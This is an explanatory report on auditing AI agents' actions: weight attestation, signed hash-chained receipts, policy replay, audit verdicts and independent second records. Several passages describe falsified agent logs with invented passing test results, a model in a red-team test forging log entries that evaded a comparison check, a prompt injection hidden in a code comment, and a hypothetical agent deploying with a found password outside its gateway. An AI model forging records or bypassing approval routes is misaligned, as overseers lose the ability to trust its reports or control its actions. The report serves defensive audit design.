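When software loads a model, it can hash the files that hold the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) and add the result to the machine's measurements. If the weights are public, a reviewer can download them and compute the reference value. The verifier also has to check the software that does the hashing, because an altered version could hash one model and run another.

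Running the model in a trusted execution environment slows it only slightly. Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured 4–8% lower throughput on NVIDIA's H100 GPU, with smaller losses for larger batches and longer inputs. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports an overhead below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and near zero for one with 70 billion. The main obstacle is that the system has to be built to measure the model, and Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this.

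#### Running the model again

A reviewer who has the model could give it the same input and compare the outputs. Models usually choose each token, a word or part of a word, with some randomness, so the reviewer also needs the random seed, the number that determines those choices. Even then the outputs may differ, because computers round the results of additions and the order of the additions can affect the total:

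- (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001
- 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A busy server may add numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which can slightly change the result. If two tokens are almost equally likely, that small change can affect which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. Forcing a fixed order everywhere slows the GPU down. *LLM-42* (2026) instead generates text at normal speed, checks it in a second pass and goes back when the results don't match.

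*DiFR* (2025) tolerates the rounding differences. It uses a trusted copy of the model and the same seed to predict each token, then measures how far the actual output departs from those predictions. With 300 tokens of output, it separated runs of the claimed model almost perfectly from runs of a version compressed to 4 bits per weight. A variant that also uses values from inside the model needed only two tokens.

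The basic method adds no overhead for the provider, but the reviewer needs compute for a second run. That run can take less compute than the original, because models typically process existing text 3 to 10 times faster than they generate it, according to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). The call that starts a deployment may be only a few dozen tokens long, so the reviewer should check the output of the agent's whole run. For this check, the harness has to keep the full input and the seed.

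#### Proving the computation

A cryptographic proof can show that an output came from a particular set of weights, without a trusted chip and without the reviewer rerunning the model. The provider publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash would, and then proves that it used those weights to compute the output. A zero-knowledge proof also keeps the weights secret.

*Sable* (2026) compares the cost of several proof systems. This table converts its figures to seconds of proving time for each billion parameters and 1,000 tokens:

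| System | Model | Time | Zero-knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 30.2 s | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.48–0.75 s | No |
| FlashProve | A much larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token | 0.56 s per billion parameters used | Yes |

At these rates, proving 1,000 tokens takes about six and a half minutes with zkLLM on the 13-billion-parameter model, and 15 to 24 seconds with Sable on the 32-billion-parameter one. Sable ran on a more powerful GPU, which explains part of the difference. The systems also prove slightly different things, since zkLLM approximates some of the model's calculations while Sable reproduces every rounding step exactly.

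A long agent run could produce 100,000 tokens. At Sable's rate, the proof would take roughly 26 to 40 minutes, and probably longer, because the time per token tends to rise with longer texts. The proofs can be small, though. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the calculation into parts and produces a proof of less than 4 kilobytes for each. But someone still has to vouch that the committed weights belong to the model the operator promised.

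For everyday agent actions, measuring the weights is the most practical of the three because it adds only a few percent of overhead. Rerunning a public model works well for checking a sample of those measurements. Proofs make more sense for a few valuable decisions where the parties can't agree on whose hardware to trust.

### When the model runs at a provider

Many agents send their requests to a model on another company's servers. The agent's operator can attest to its own harness and gateway, but the quote from its machine doesn't cover the provider's machine, so the entry `model-2026-09` in the release record shows only which model the harness requested or which name the provider returned. If the provider signed each response together with the request and the model's name, it couldn't later deny having named that model, but the signature wouldn't prove that the named model produced the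 response.

The provider could offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment and sending customers its quotes. *OTRO* reports that Meta and Google, like Microsoft, are building confidential services of this kind. If the weights are secret, customers can't compute the reference value. An outside evaluator with access to the model could sign a hash of the weights, so customers could check that they are getting the model the evaluator tested. Without an evaluator, matching hashes show only that the weights haven't changed.

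A customer can also check for model changes without the provider's help, by repeating prompts and comparing the answers. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that used such comparisons to detect a switch to a cheaper or less precise version. The comparisons can give a customer reason to suspect a service, but they don't show which model handled the release at 21:14, because the provider may send different requests to different models.

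### Trust in the chip and in the decision

Hardware attestation replaces some trust in the operator with trust in the chip maker. If the maker certified a false key, or a thief extracted a genuine one, someone could sign measurements for software that never ran. Researchers have also published physical attacks on trusted execution environments, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that newer designs have given up resistance to such attacks in exchange for lower overhead. An operator that wants to convince a sceptical customer should therefore avoid keeping the machine in its own building.

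Even a perfect quote doesn't show that an agent made a good decision. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a code comment, and the release agent reads it and requests a deployment with a harmful setting that no rule forbids. The chip, harness, policy and model are all genuine, so every measurement matches its reference value, just as it would for a harmless release.

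## How an outsider checks the records and reaches a verdict

A customer who wants to know how the broken release reached production may get a folder from the operator containing the release record, the rest of the chain, the attestations and the policy files. The customer can check most of this offline, without the operator's help. In *CATP* (2026), a system for authorising agents on a local machine, the receipt and the exported log entry are each just under a kilobyte, and the check takes a median of 174 milliseconds. A public key is the only thing the verifier has to trust independently.

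### The checks in order

| Check | What the customer does | What a failure means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Key source | Gets the gateway's public key from somewhere other than the record | The customer can't tell who signed, though the record may be genuine |
| 2. Key validity | Confirms that the key was valid when the gateway decided | Someone may have used a retired or stolen key |
| 3. Canonical bytes | Rebuilds the exact bytes that the gateway signed | The record is malformed or follows another format |
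| 4. Signature | Checks the signature against those bytes | The record has changed, or the key or the bytes are wrong |
| 5. Chain | Follows the hashes to a checkpoint that the operator doesn't control | Someone changed or removed records; without a checkpoint, the latest ones may be missing |
| 6. Freshness | Compares each attestation's expiry time with the time of the decision | The gateway accepted outdated evidence |
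| 7. Policy version | Hashes the policy files and finds out which version applied | The gateway used other rules than it should have |
| 8. Policy replay | Applies the policy to the recorded facts | The gateway made an error, someone overrode it, or an input is missing |
| 9. Grant | Compares the approved arguments with those of the action | Nobody approved this particular action |

A forger can easily get past checks 3 and 4 if the customer skips check 1. The forger writes a false record, signs it with a new key and includes the matching public key in the record, so the signature verifies. Farley considers this worse than having no signature because it gives false assurance. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) also puts the public key in every record, but requires the verifier to compare it with a copy from a separate channel. The operator's website can serve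 as that channel, but a copy the customer saved when signing the contract is better because the operator can change the website later.

Attestations need the same care, because a gateway could write "tests passed", add the test pipeline's name and sign the statement itself. Farley counts an attestation as independent only if its signature verifies under a key that the customer obtained elsewhere and knows belongs to a party the record signer doesn't control. A key that merely differs from the record signer's isn't enough, since an operator can create as many keys as it likes.

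The second check has a weakness, because the time in the record comes from the gateway's clock. A thief with a key that expired in October could sign a record in December and date it September. An outside timestamp helps by showing that a genuine record existed by a certain time. Sirkkavaara allows several timestamps per receipt, but they can come from a server the operator runs, so the customer has to check who issued them.

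If the signature check fails, Sahu's format can help distinguish tampering from bytes that the customer's software rebuilt incorrectly. Each record includes the hash of the previous line exactly as the gateway wrote it, with no canonicalisation. Suppose a record with the name André fails the signature check, but the line's hash matches the one in the next record, whose signature is valid. Nobody without the signing key can have changed the line since the next record was signed, so the software probably rebuilt the é incorrectly. Sahu also requires the software to report every failure at its position in the log and never skip the line.

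How fresh a receipt must be depends on why someone is checking it. If an agent presents a receipt as a current permission, Farley suggests rejecting it after 24 hours by default. He exempts audits because this rule would reject nearly everything in them. In an audit, the evidence must have been fresh when the gateway made its decision. A scan result that expired at 21:15 was fresh enough for a decision at 21:14, even if the customer reads it in March.

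Farley's draft makes no such exception for policies. Verifiers following it would compare the policy digest with the policy currently in force, so every receipt from before the latest policy change would fail. An auditor should use the policy that was in force at the time of the decision. Published policy files don't show which one that was, because an operator could publish a strict policy and a lax one and apply whichever suited the release. If the chain also recorded each policy change and a checkpoint covered those records, the operator couldn't alter the recorded dates afterwards.

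In the last check of Sirkkavaara's July 2026 version, the verifier works out the answer instead of reading it from a field. It hashes the agent, the type of action, its scope and its arguments. If this hash differs from the approved one, the answer is "deny". If the hashes match but the expected outcome has changed, the answer is "revise".

All nine checks concern the decision. Sirkkavaara defines a separate execution receipt to show whether the action then ran. This receipt contains the hash of the decision receipt and the status "executed" or "refused".

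Some folders will lack something that a check needs. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026) lets the verifier choose which items are mandatory beyond a fixed core. Even an optional witness signature must verify if it is present, so an operator can't include an invalid one. A missing item doesn't make the record false, and the European standard for validating signatures reflects this by allowing the results "passed", "failed" and "indeterminate", according to T1T's *Signature validation*, a vendor's documentation.

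### Replaying the policy and rerunning the model

The eighth check works because a policy engine always gives the same decision for the same action, policy and system state. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) gives an example from his own gateway. An agent asks to send an email, and version 12 of the policy returns "defer", meaning a person has to approve. Replaying the request with the same policy and state returns "defer" again, while replaying it with a stricter policy returns "deny". A reviewer can likewise replay last night's release under a proposed rule to find out whether the rule would have stopped it.

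The record in Fatmi's example contains a hash of the request, the label `policies:v12` and a hash of the state, so the reviewer still needs the request, the policy files and the state themselves for a replay.

Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a more complete record from a working policy engine, with the full input, the result and the policy revision. Some policies also depend on answers that can change, such as a web service's list of the hours when releases are allowed. The engine can log these answers, so a replay uses the one from 21:14 instead of querying the service again the next morning, but it drops these answers if the log entry gets too large. Operators can also erase fields or keep whole decisions out of the log. The engine lists the erased fields, so the reviewer can see why a replay is impossible.

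Rerunning the model is less reliable, because rounding differences can change the output even with the same seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of this variation to batching, citing work by Thinking Machines Lab. A server processes requests from several users together, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds numbers. The same request in an identical batch may well give the same result, but the reviewer can't recreate the traffic from the time of the original request.

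Thinking Machines Lab also wrote replacement routines whose results don't depend on the batch. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that these routines gave identical output in 1,000 runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, but cut throughput by about 61.5%. It also reports that the overhead of LLM-42, the method that checks text in a second pass, grows with the share of requests that need repeatable output. A provider could therefore reserve LLM-42 for governed actions. *DiFR* points out that the reviewer also needs the same model, software and type of chip to get an exact match.

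A successful policy replay shows that the gateway's decision follows from the recorded facts and rules, but not that the facts were true. A successful rerun of the model shows that the model produces the recorded request from the recorded input, which is useful if the operator might have swapped the model or edited the transcript. It doesn't show that the agent had permission. In a dispute about permission, the policy replay is the relevant check, and it also takes much less compute.

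### From one action to a claim about many

Companies usually make claims about many actions, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- The policy and its version
- The actions and the period that the claim covers
- The records needed to check it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- The decision rule

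The claim about emails has none of these, and neither does "our agent is safe". Zhao adapts the definition from professional assurance work, in which an auditor accepts a job only if there are suitable criteria and obtainable evidence. Fixing the decision rule early is important because an operator who finds an awkward email could otherwise decide that it never counted.

For a claim that every action in scope met a policy, there are three verdicts:

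- **Contradicted:** the records establish that at least one action in scope violated the policy. If the violation is an absence, such as a missing grant, the log that should contain the grant must be complete for the relevant period.
- **Supported:** the evidence shows that the records include every action in scope, and each one complied.
- **Undecidable:** neither of the above holds. The auditor then has to state which record is missing.

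Nian and colleagues also use "undecidable", but they apply it to a single action. A claim about many actions can be undecidable even if every recorded action complied, because some actions may be missing from the records.

### The March emails

Zhao works through an example with records made up for teaching, so no agent ran. In the example, a firm's agent summarises documents and emails them to people outside the firm. The auditor rewrites the firm's claim as "Every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 met policy P-7, version 3." Under P-7, a signed-in person must approve a grant for the recipient and the attachment's hash before the agent sends the email. One grant may cover several documents for the same recipient.

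This is narrower than the firm's original claim, since it leaves out emails without attachments. The relevant logs are the agent's own, the authorisation server's log of grants, and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. The example has five states of evidence, A to E.

In state A, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any domain and includes an approval step. The configuration shows what the agent could do but not what it sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.

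State B adds all three logs for one email, `tx-19`. The agent's log refers to grant `g-5531`. The server recorded a person's approval of that grant at 10:02:11, and the gateway recorded the delivery at 10:02:15. The recipient and the attachment's hash match in all three logs, so this email complied. To support the whole claim, the logs would have to show the same for every other delivery.

State C concerns `tx-23`, which the agent sent to a press address on 6 March. Its log contains a confirmation from the chat window but no grant. The gateway recorded the delivery, and the server's log, which is complete for the relevant period, has no grant that covers it, so the email violated P-7 and the claim is contradicted. The user may well have wanted to send the email, but P-7 requires a grant, not just a click in the agent's own interface.

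In state D, the agent's log contains no grant for `tx-31` and lacks the identifier that would link the email to other logs. The firm has also lost the server's log for that hour in a storage migration. The grant may have existed, so this email's verdict is undecidable, and the auditor reports the lost log as a separate problem. The claim still fails if the lost hour came after `tx-23`, because a grant issued then couldn't have covered `tx-23`.

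In state E, the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and it passes every check. It contains three emails, but the gateway shows four from the agent's account. The server has no grant for the fourth. That email would be another violation if the agent sent it, but people also use the account. The verdict on that email is undecidable until another record identifies the sender. The firm could avoid this next time by having the gateway record which program sent each email.

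### Why one exception is enough

Zhao proves that the verdict in state C is correct whatever else happened in March. Zhao assumes that the agent and its operator may leave actions out of their log but never invent any, and that the gateway and the server accurately record what passes through them.

1. The gateway's log shows the delivery, and the agent's own log shows that the agent sent the email. Under the assumptions, the agent did send it.
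2. The server's log is complete, so it would contain any grant that covered the email. It contains none, so no such grant existed.
3. The claim was that every email had a grant. At least one didn't, so the claim is false.

The missing records could not change this. Supporting the claim is much harder. Even if an auditor matched 10,000 emails to valid grants, a single unrecorded email without a valid grant would make the claim false. The auditor therefore also needs evidence that would reveal such an email, such as the log of a gateway that every external email must pass through.

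This makes "every" a risky word for an operator, since one violation among 10,000 emails contradicts the claim. A claim about "at least 99.9% of emails" might be more useful to a customer, but it needs a different decision rule. Zhao doesn't cover sampling or how large an error has to be before it matters, both of which professional auditors consider, and hasn't tested the method yet.

### Checking experiments with ClaimReceipt

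In *ClaimReceipt*, Zhu and Chang (2026) tested a program that checks claims about experiments with AI agents, such as "this safeguard improved the results". It tests whether an auditor can recompute the claim from the stored evidence, and whether that evidence covers every run the experimenters had committed to. It then gives a verdict of "pass", "invalid" or "inconclusive".

Their definition of sufficient evidence is close to the argument about missing fields. Let φ(τ) be the evidence that a run τ leaves behind, and c(τ) the true answer to the question about that run. The evidence is sufficient if, for any two possible runs,

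φ(τ₁) = φ(τ₂) ⇒ c(τ₁) = c(τ₂)

An outsider can settle a question from the records only if any two runs that leave the same evidence have the same answer. For example, a buyer's gain from a hotel booking depends on how much the room was worth to that buyer. If the log contains only the price, a good deal and a bad one can look identical, even if the log is signed.

Zhu and Chang ran the program on 1,392 records from six earlier sets of simulated sales between buyers and sellers:

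- **600 records with scripted sellers:** the program replayed each sale from the seller's rules to the final figures.
- **792 records from experiments with language models:** the program started from the recorded offer and replayed the buyer's choice and the figures. It didn't ask a model to produce the offer again.

Every replayed result matched exactly. Starting from the recorded offer is a sensible way to avoid rerunning the model, because everything after the model's output is ordinary code. A reviewer checking an agent's release request could likewise start from the recorded tool call.

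The program also reproduced all five verdicts from an earlier manual audit. It found one comparison invalid because the sellers with safeguards used a different offer format from those without, so the format could have caused the difference. In another experiment, the safeguards had an average effect of +37.6, but the 95% interval ran from −34.2 to 109.3, so the program returned "inconclusive". Five verdicts are a small sample, and Zhu and Chang acknowledge that a much cruder program could have matched them.

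They then ran a new experiment with 30 sales. Before it started, they signed a list of all 30, and afterwards they withheld some of the evidence to see how the program would respond:

| Evidence provided | Does it cover all 30 sales? | Are the accounts correct? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everything | Pass | Pass |
| Everything except one final receipt | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| All receipts, but no private buyer data | Pass | Inconclusive |

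Recording added only 0.021% to the time the model took and used about 9.9 kilobytes of storage per sale. But all the evidence comes from one simulated hotel market, and a single operator held all the keys. The specification may also be hard for others to apply. Zhu and Chang asked a language model to predict the program's verdicts on 11 planted faults from the specification alone, and it got three right.

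The withheld receipt was the last in the chain, so the program could detect that it was missing only by comparing the receipts with the signed list. If that sale had never been on the list, the program could not have detected the missing receipt.

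## Actions that were never recorded, and independent second records

Zhu and Chang could detect the withheld receipt in their hotel experiment because they had signed a list of all 30 sales before starting. An agent at work has no such list, because nobody knows in advance which actions it will take. If it takes 20 governed actions and its harness writes 19 records, all 19 can have valid signatures and correct links, and a customer's checkpoint will match them. The sequence numbers don't reveal the gap either, because the harness numbers only the records it writes.

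Such a chain has integrity because nobody has changed its entries, but it is incomplete because one governed action has no entry. Financial auditors already treat these as separate questions. Zhao points to ISA 315, an international auditing standard that distinguishes whether recorded events happened from whether every event was recorded. Auditors look for missing entries by tracing an outside source, such as a third party's confirmation, into the company's books, but most agents have no such source.

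### One log, two possible histories

Suppose a company claims that every release its agent made in November had two approvals. The agent's log contains 12 releases, each with two approvals. At least two histories fit this log:

- **World 1:** the agent made these 12 releases and no others.
- **World 2:** the agent also made a thirteenth, without approval, using a deployment password it had found in a configuration file. Nothing wrote a record of it.

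Zhao's proof uses two worlds, where a world is one full history of the period, including its records. A claim is true in one world and false in the other, but the log is byte-for-byte identical in both. A rule for reaching verdicts is sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

1. A rule that reads only the log has the same input in both worlds, so it returns the same verdict in both.
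2. "Supported" would be wrong in world 2, and "contradicted" would be wrong in world 1.
3. A sound rule must therefore return "undecidable".

The general result follows from constructing a second world. If the claim is true in one world, and someone could add a violating action to it without changing any independent record that the rule reads, the agent and its operator can leave that action out of their own log. The second world then has the same records, but the claim is false, so "supported" would be wrong there. "Supported" is also wrong in any world where the claim is already false, so no sound rule can return it from such records.

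Signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints of the agent's log can't reveal an action that was never recorded, because the omission doesn't alter any of them. Similarly, if only the agent's own interface recorded that a person approved a release, the records could be the same even if nobody had approved it.

#### How well the assumptions hold

Real software can break Zhao's assumption that the agent and its operator never invent actions, as the experiments below show. Dropping this assumption doesn't help the company, because it only adds worlds that fit the same records, but it does weaken findings of violation. In the March example, the evidence that the agent had sent the email to the press address came from the agent's own log, where an operator could invent an entry to blame the agent for an employee's email.

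The model also assumes that independent writers are accurate and outside the audited party's control. If a customer doesn't accept another team's mail gateway as independent, the proof applies to the two logs together.

A sound rule must never be wrong, but auditors usually accept some risk of error. An auditor might therefore need to show only that unrecorded releases are unlikely. The auditor can't estimate that risk from the agent's log alone, and would also need to know which other routes to production exist and whether anything records their use.

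### What real records leave out

Dai and colleagues studied how reliable coding agents' records are in practice. Their audit covered sixteen frameworks, and in all of them only the harness writes the records. They ran five of these frameworks on 14 programming tasks, eight modelled on failures in production systems and six taken from a public benchmark. They did 140 runs with Claude Sonnet 5, 140 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and 84 with GPT-5.5, each lasting at most seven minutes.

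The hash chain still verified for the 28 falsified aider records mentioned earlier. Half of these records lacked a reply from the model, and the other half contained an invented statement that all tests had passed.

Records also lose content even when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts one tool call per reply. If the model sends more than one, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but saves neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. It also keeps no record of some calls that it rejects because of their arguments. In 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5, the record was missing tool calls that the model had made.

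These records omit the agent's first attempt and its rejection, which a reviewer needs to tell a clean run from a retry. They omit no changes to the software, because the rejected calls never ran. Dai and colleagues found that 33 of 365 unaltered records would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent, and a reader can't tell from a record itself whether it is one of the 33.

### Whether a careful reader would notice

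Someone reading the record closely might still sense that something is wrong. To test this, Dai and colleagues took 115 records and made a copy of each with one entry removed, changed or added. They refined the alterations until Claude Sonnet 5, with both versions side by side, could no longer pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Readers then judged one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Untouched originals called altered |
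| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini's high detection rate is less useful because it also flagged two in five genuine records as suspect. The human volunteers noticed 19 of 41 added entries, but only 16 of 46 removed ones and 7 of 28 changed ones. They came from the researchers' own institution, so professional auditors might do better.

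Omissions were just as hard to spot when the question was direct. Asked whether an aider record was a faithful account of the run, Claude said no for 7 of the 14 records that lacked a reply and for 5 of 13 honest ones. It rejected all 14 records with the invented test result, perhaps because they contained no output from that test. DeepSeek rejected 11 of those 14, but it also rejected 11 of 14 honest records, so its rejections did little to distinguish false records from honest ones.

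The models also overestimated how much of their evidence came from something other than the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label those that came from other sources. Claude labeled 87% of its passages this way, but a mechanical check of who wrote each passage put the share at 69%. The figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. This matters for companies that plan to have a language model review their agents' logs. The models were good at finding the software fault, which Claude named in 91% of runs, but a correct diagnosis doesn't show that the record is true.

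### Comparing two accounts in both directions

A second writer is a party outside the agent's control that keeps its own record of the same actions. In the experiments, this was the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the harness ran. It kept a ledger at the two points that a harness can't avoid:

- **Between harness and model**, it logged every request and every reply.
- **Between harness and computer**, it logged every program that started, with its exit code (the number a program returns to report success or failure), and every file that changed.

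A program then compares the ledger with the harness's record, entry by entry. Entries found only in the ledger are omissions, while entries found only in the record are ones the harness invented or changed. The program must check for both, because a search for omissions alone would not report the invented test result. Each record format needs 15 to 26 lines of rules for splitting the file into entries, plus a few exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes.

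| Test | Alterations reported | Untouched records flagged in error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| aider runs with false records | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude runs, with the original at hand | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
| DeepSeek runs, one record at a time | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, with all rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |

The GPT-5.5 result is the most convincing, because Dai and colleagues committed to every rule before the first run. Its zero false alarms refer to the search for invented or changed entries. The search for omissions flagged 15 of the 84 untouched records, each time because SWE-agent had dropped real tool calls. The single false alarm in the DeepSeek test is less reliable, since the researchers wrote some exemptions after reading those records. With only the exemptions named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 originals. Most of these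 flags had the same harmless cause, which is that the last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the ledger has no copy of it.

#### What the comparison missed

In the GPT-5.5 test, the comparison missed an alteration to that last tool output because the ledger held only the program's exit code, not its text. In the DeepSeek test, it missed five invented entries. Three copied text already in the ledger, and two were in places the rules don't cover, such as the user's prompt.

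A model acting as an attacker also found the copying weakness when Dai and colleagues gave it the rules and the ledger and asked it to add entries that the comparison would accept. All 35 attempts that reused a genuine sentence from the record succeeded, while all 65 with new text failed. The researchers then changed one line so that each ledger entry could match only one entry in the record. Although the attacker knew about this change, all 50 of its attempts in the next round failed. However, the stricter rule wrongly flagged 2 of 21 genuine records from another harness.

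False records are harder to detect when the harness also gives the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness replace failing test results with passing ones before either the model or the record received them. The ledger of model traffic then contained the same false results as the record, so the two agreed. The exit codes revealed the deception in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A second record of what the model read therefore can't replace a record of what the programs did.

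An operator who controls the ledger could rewrite it to match the record, so without an outside copy, comparing the two shows only that they agree. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the researchers retrieved OpenAI's stored copies of all 708 model calls, and each was identical to the ledger's copy.

### Ways to get a second record

These tests covered short coding tasks in a closed sandbox. A company's agent also acts on payment systems, mail servers and other companies' services, where a log of local programs may show that a request left the machine but not what happened at the other end. There are several ways to get an independent record of such actions, or to keep records from going missing:

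| Method | Who must cooperate | What still escapes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A gateway that no action can avoid | The operator and whoever runs the systems behind the gateway | Routes that nobody closed; actions that a person carries out at the agent's request |
| Receipts signed by the receiving service | Every service that the agent calls | Calls to other services; local actions; false receipts from a dishonest service |
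| Submission to several logs | The signer of the receipts, the log operators and the reader | Actions for which nobody created a receipt |
| A record before the action may run | The operator of the gateway and of the evidence store | Actions outside the gateway; whether a permitted action took place |

#### A gateway that no action can avoid

The operator can make every release pass through the gateway by keeping deployment passwords away from the agent, having the deployment system accept requests only from the gateway, and blocking other network connections. Dai and colleagues blocked other connections in the GPT-5.5 runs. The harness could connect outside the sandbox only through the logging program, and no other outside connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs.

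An auditor should test this barrier, for example by attempting a deployment with the agent's own credentials and without the gateway, because a diagram of the barrier is weak evidence that it works. The gateway also has to log which program made each request, as the fourth email in the March example showed.

Comparing the gateway's log with the evidence records again reveals mismatches in both directions. If the log contains a release with no evidence record, the agent's harness failed to record it. A record of a release that never reached the gateway is either invented or a sign that the release took another route. The number of mismatches can also be used to estimate coverage.

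#### Receipts from the service that receives the action

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service at the other end sign the record. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

1. The agent's owner gives it an access token that contains the owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature covers this key, so the agent can't substitute another.
2. The agent presents the token when it calls a service. The service checks the token and carries out or refuses the action.
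3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the time, the result, and hashes of the input and output. It encrypts the receipt for the owner and signs it with its own key.
4. The service submits the receipt to a public transparency log.
5. The owner searches the log for the token's hash, checks the signatures and decrypts the receipts.

If an outside company hosts the checkout page, its receipt would show that a release with a given hash arrived, even if the agent's harness recorded nothing. The operator can't forge the receipt without the hosting company's key. On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real log.

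How much a signed receipt proves depends on who signs it. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent signs a receipt for each tool call with a key the model doesn't have. The receipts expose a model that refers to a call it never made, but the operator controls the software and could leave calls out. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes receipts with two signatures, one from the agent and one from the service that enforces the policy. If one operator runs both the agent and the service, the two signatures come from the same party.

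The main obstacle is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services would have to do extra work that mostly benefits their customers' auditors. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, or that agent payment systems could make settlement depend on them.

Even with wide adoption, an empty log could mean the agent did nothing or that it acted where nobody issues receipts. The search also finds only receipts for tokens the owner knows about, so if the agent used a password it had found, the owner would have no hash to search for. Figuera sketches a partial remedy in which chosen services issue a "heartbeat" receipt every few seconds, so that a missing one suggests somebody is blocking receipts. These heartbeats would not reveal a call to a service outside the scheme.

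A service could also collude with the operator to issue false receipts. If the action involved several services, missing receipts from the others would be suspicious but not conclusive.

#### Several logs

A proof that a receipt is in a log doesn't show that the log's operator returned every matching receipt. Suppose a log holds 20 receipts for a token and its operator returns 10. All 10 pass every check, and the token's owner can't tell that the others exist. The omission may be accidental, because the log's search index may be incomplete. Sello uses a public log called Rekor. According to Figuera, Rekor's index may not support searches for a token's hash without extra software.

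If the service submits each receipt to three independent logs and the owner searches all three, a receipt stays hidden only if all three operators withhold it. The owner can also download an entire log and search it locally, which takes more work but prevents the operator from leaving matches out of the search results. Alternatively, the operator can sign a statement that the results contain every match up to a given size of the log, so that the owner could later prove that they were incomplete. None of these methods can recover a receipt that the service never submitted.

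#### A record before the action may run

A crash between an action and its record would leave the action unrecorded, so Muruaga has the gateway write the record first. The gateway checks that it can reach the evidence store and refuses the action if it can't. It then saves the request, the policy version and the decision before letting the action run. Muruaga concludes that no executed action can lack evidence.

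This is true only of actions that pass through the gateway, and only if the gateway and the store work as intended, which he assumes. The same conditions apply to Tallam's claim that the architecture produces records that are "complete by construction". The gateway should also wait for confirmation that the store has saved the record, because a store can respond to a check and then fail to save anything.

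A crash now leaves a record of an action that didn't happen, instead of an unrecorded action. This is better for a reviewer, who knows what to look for and can check the deployment system to see whether the release went live. The gateway still has to add the outcome in a separate entry, like the Closure Record described earlier. The drawback is that the agent can't deploy anything while the evidence store is down, even an urgent repair to the checkout page.

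Recording an action before it runs doesn't provide a second record from an independent party. The operator usually runs both the gateway and the store, so the method protects against crashes and careless software more than against a dishonest operator.

#### Where to start

Zhao recommends naming a second party to record each class of important action and routinely comparing the two records. Many organisations could start with records they can already access. A bank keeps its own list of payments, and a hosting company usually logs deployments. A customer who obtains such a list directly from the outside company gets much of the benefit of a signed receipt without waiting for a new protocol. If the list comes through the operator, who could have edited it, a signature from the outside company is worth the extra work.

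### When the logs are lost

Sometimes a reviewer has neither record, only the agents' finished text. Several agents may have written a report together, and someone may have pasted it into an email without any information about who wrote what. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, tested a method called implicit execution tracing, which hides a signal in the wording itself:

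1. Each agent has a secret key. As its model generates text, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding words.
2. An auditor with a registry of the keys scores each stretch of 64 tokens against all of them. Text tends to score highest with the key of the agent that wrote it.
3. Where the pattern of scores shifts, the auditor marks a boundary between two agents.

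In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent. The overlap between recovered and true passages averaged 0.81 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the similarity between the recovered and true order of agents was 0.91 to 0.95. Two language models that divided the text without keys got less than a third of the tokens right. Older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent its own key, got 74% to 84% right, so the improvement over them is modest for tokens, though much larger for the order of agents. The signal had no significant effect on how well the agents solved arithmetic and school mathematics problems.

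Finding out which agent caused a failure is harder. With the agents' names intact, a small language model identified the responsible agent in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it searched. It was right in 0% to 4% of cases without names or signals, and in 22% to 24% with names recovered from the signals.

The method also has to be in place before the logs disappear, and every agent has to cooperate. Nian, Cao and colleagues did not test it against someone who tries to remove or forge the signal. Even ordinary editing weakens the signal. When a tenth of the passages were replaced with text that carried no signal, token accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points.

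The recovered information is of limited use for governed actions. A call to `deploy_to_production` may be shorter than the 64 tokens the method scores at a time, and a report that mentions a deployment doesn't prove that the deployment happened. Nian and colleagues acknowledge in *Auditable Agents* that this kind of recovery can't check policies or repair altered records.

Copies held by other companies are a better fallback. When Dai and colleagues replaced their ledger with OpenAI's stored copies of the model calls, the comparison gave the same findings on all 84 runs. Such copies contain the tool calls the model requested and all but the last of the results the harness sent back. An organisation that wants to rely on them must first make sure the provider keeps them long enough.

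## Whether a recorded reason explains the decision

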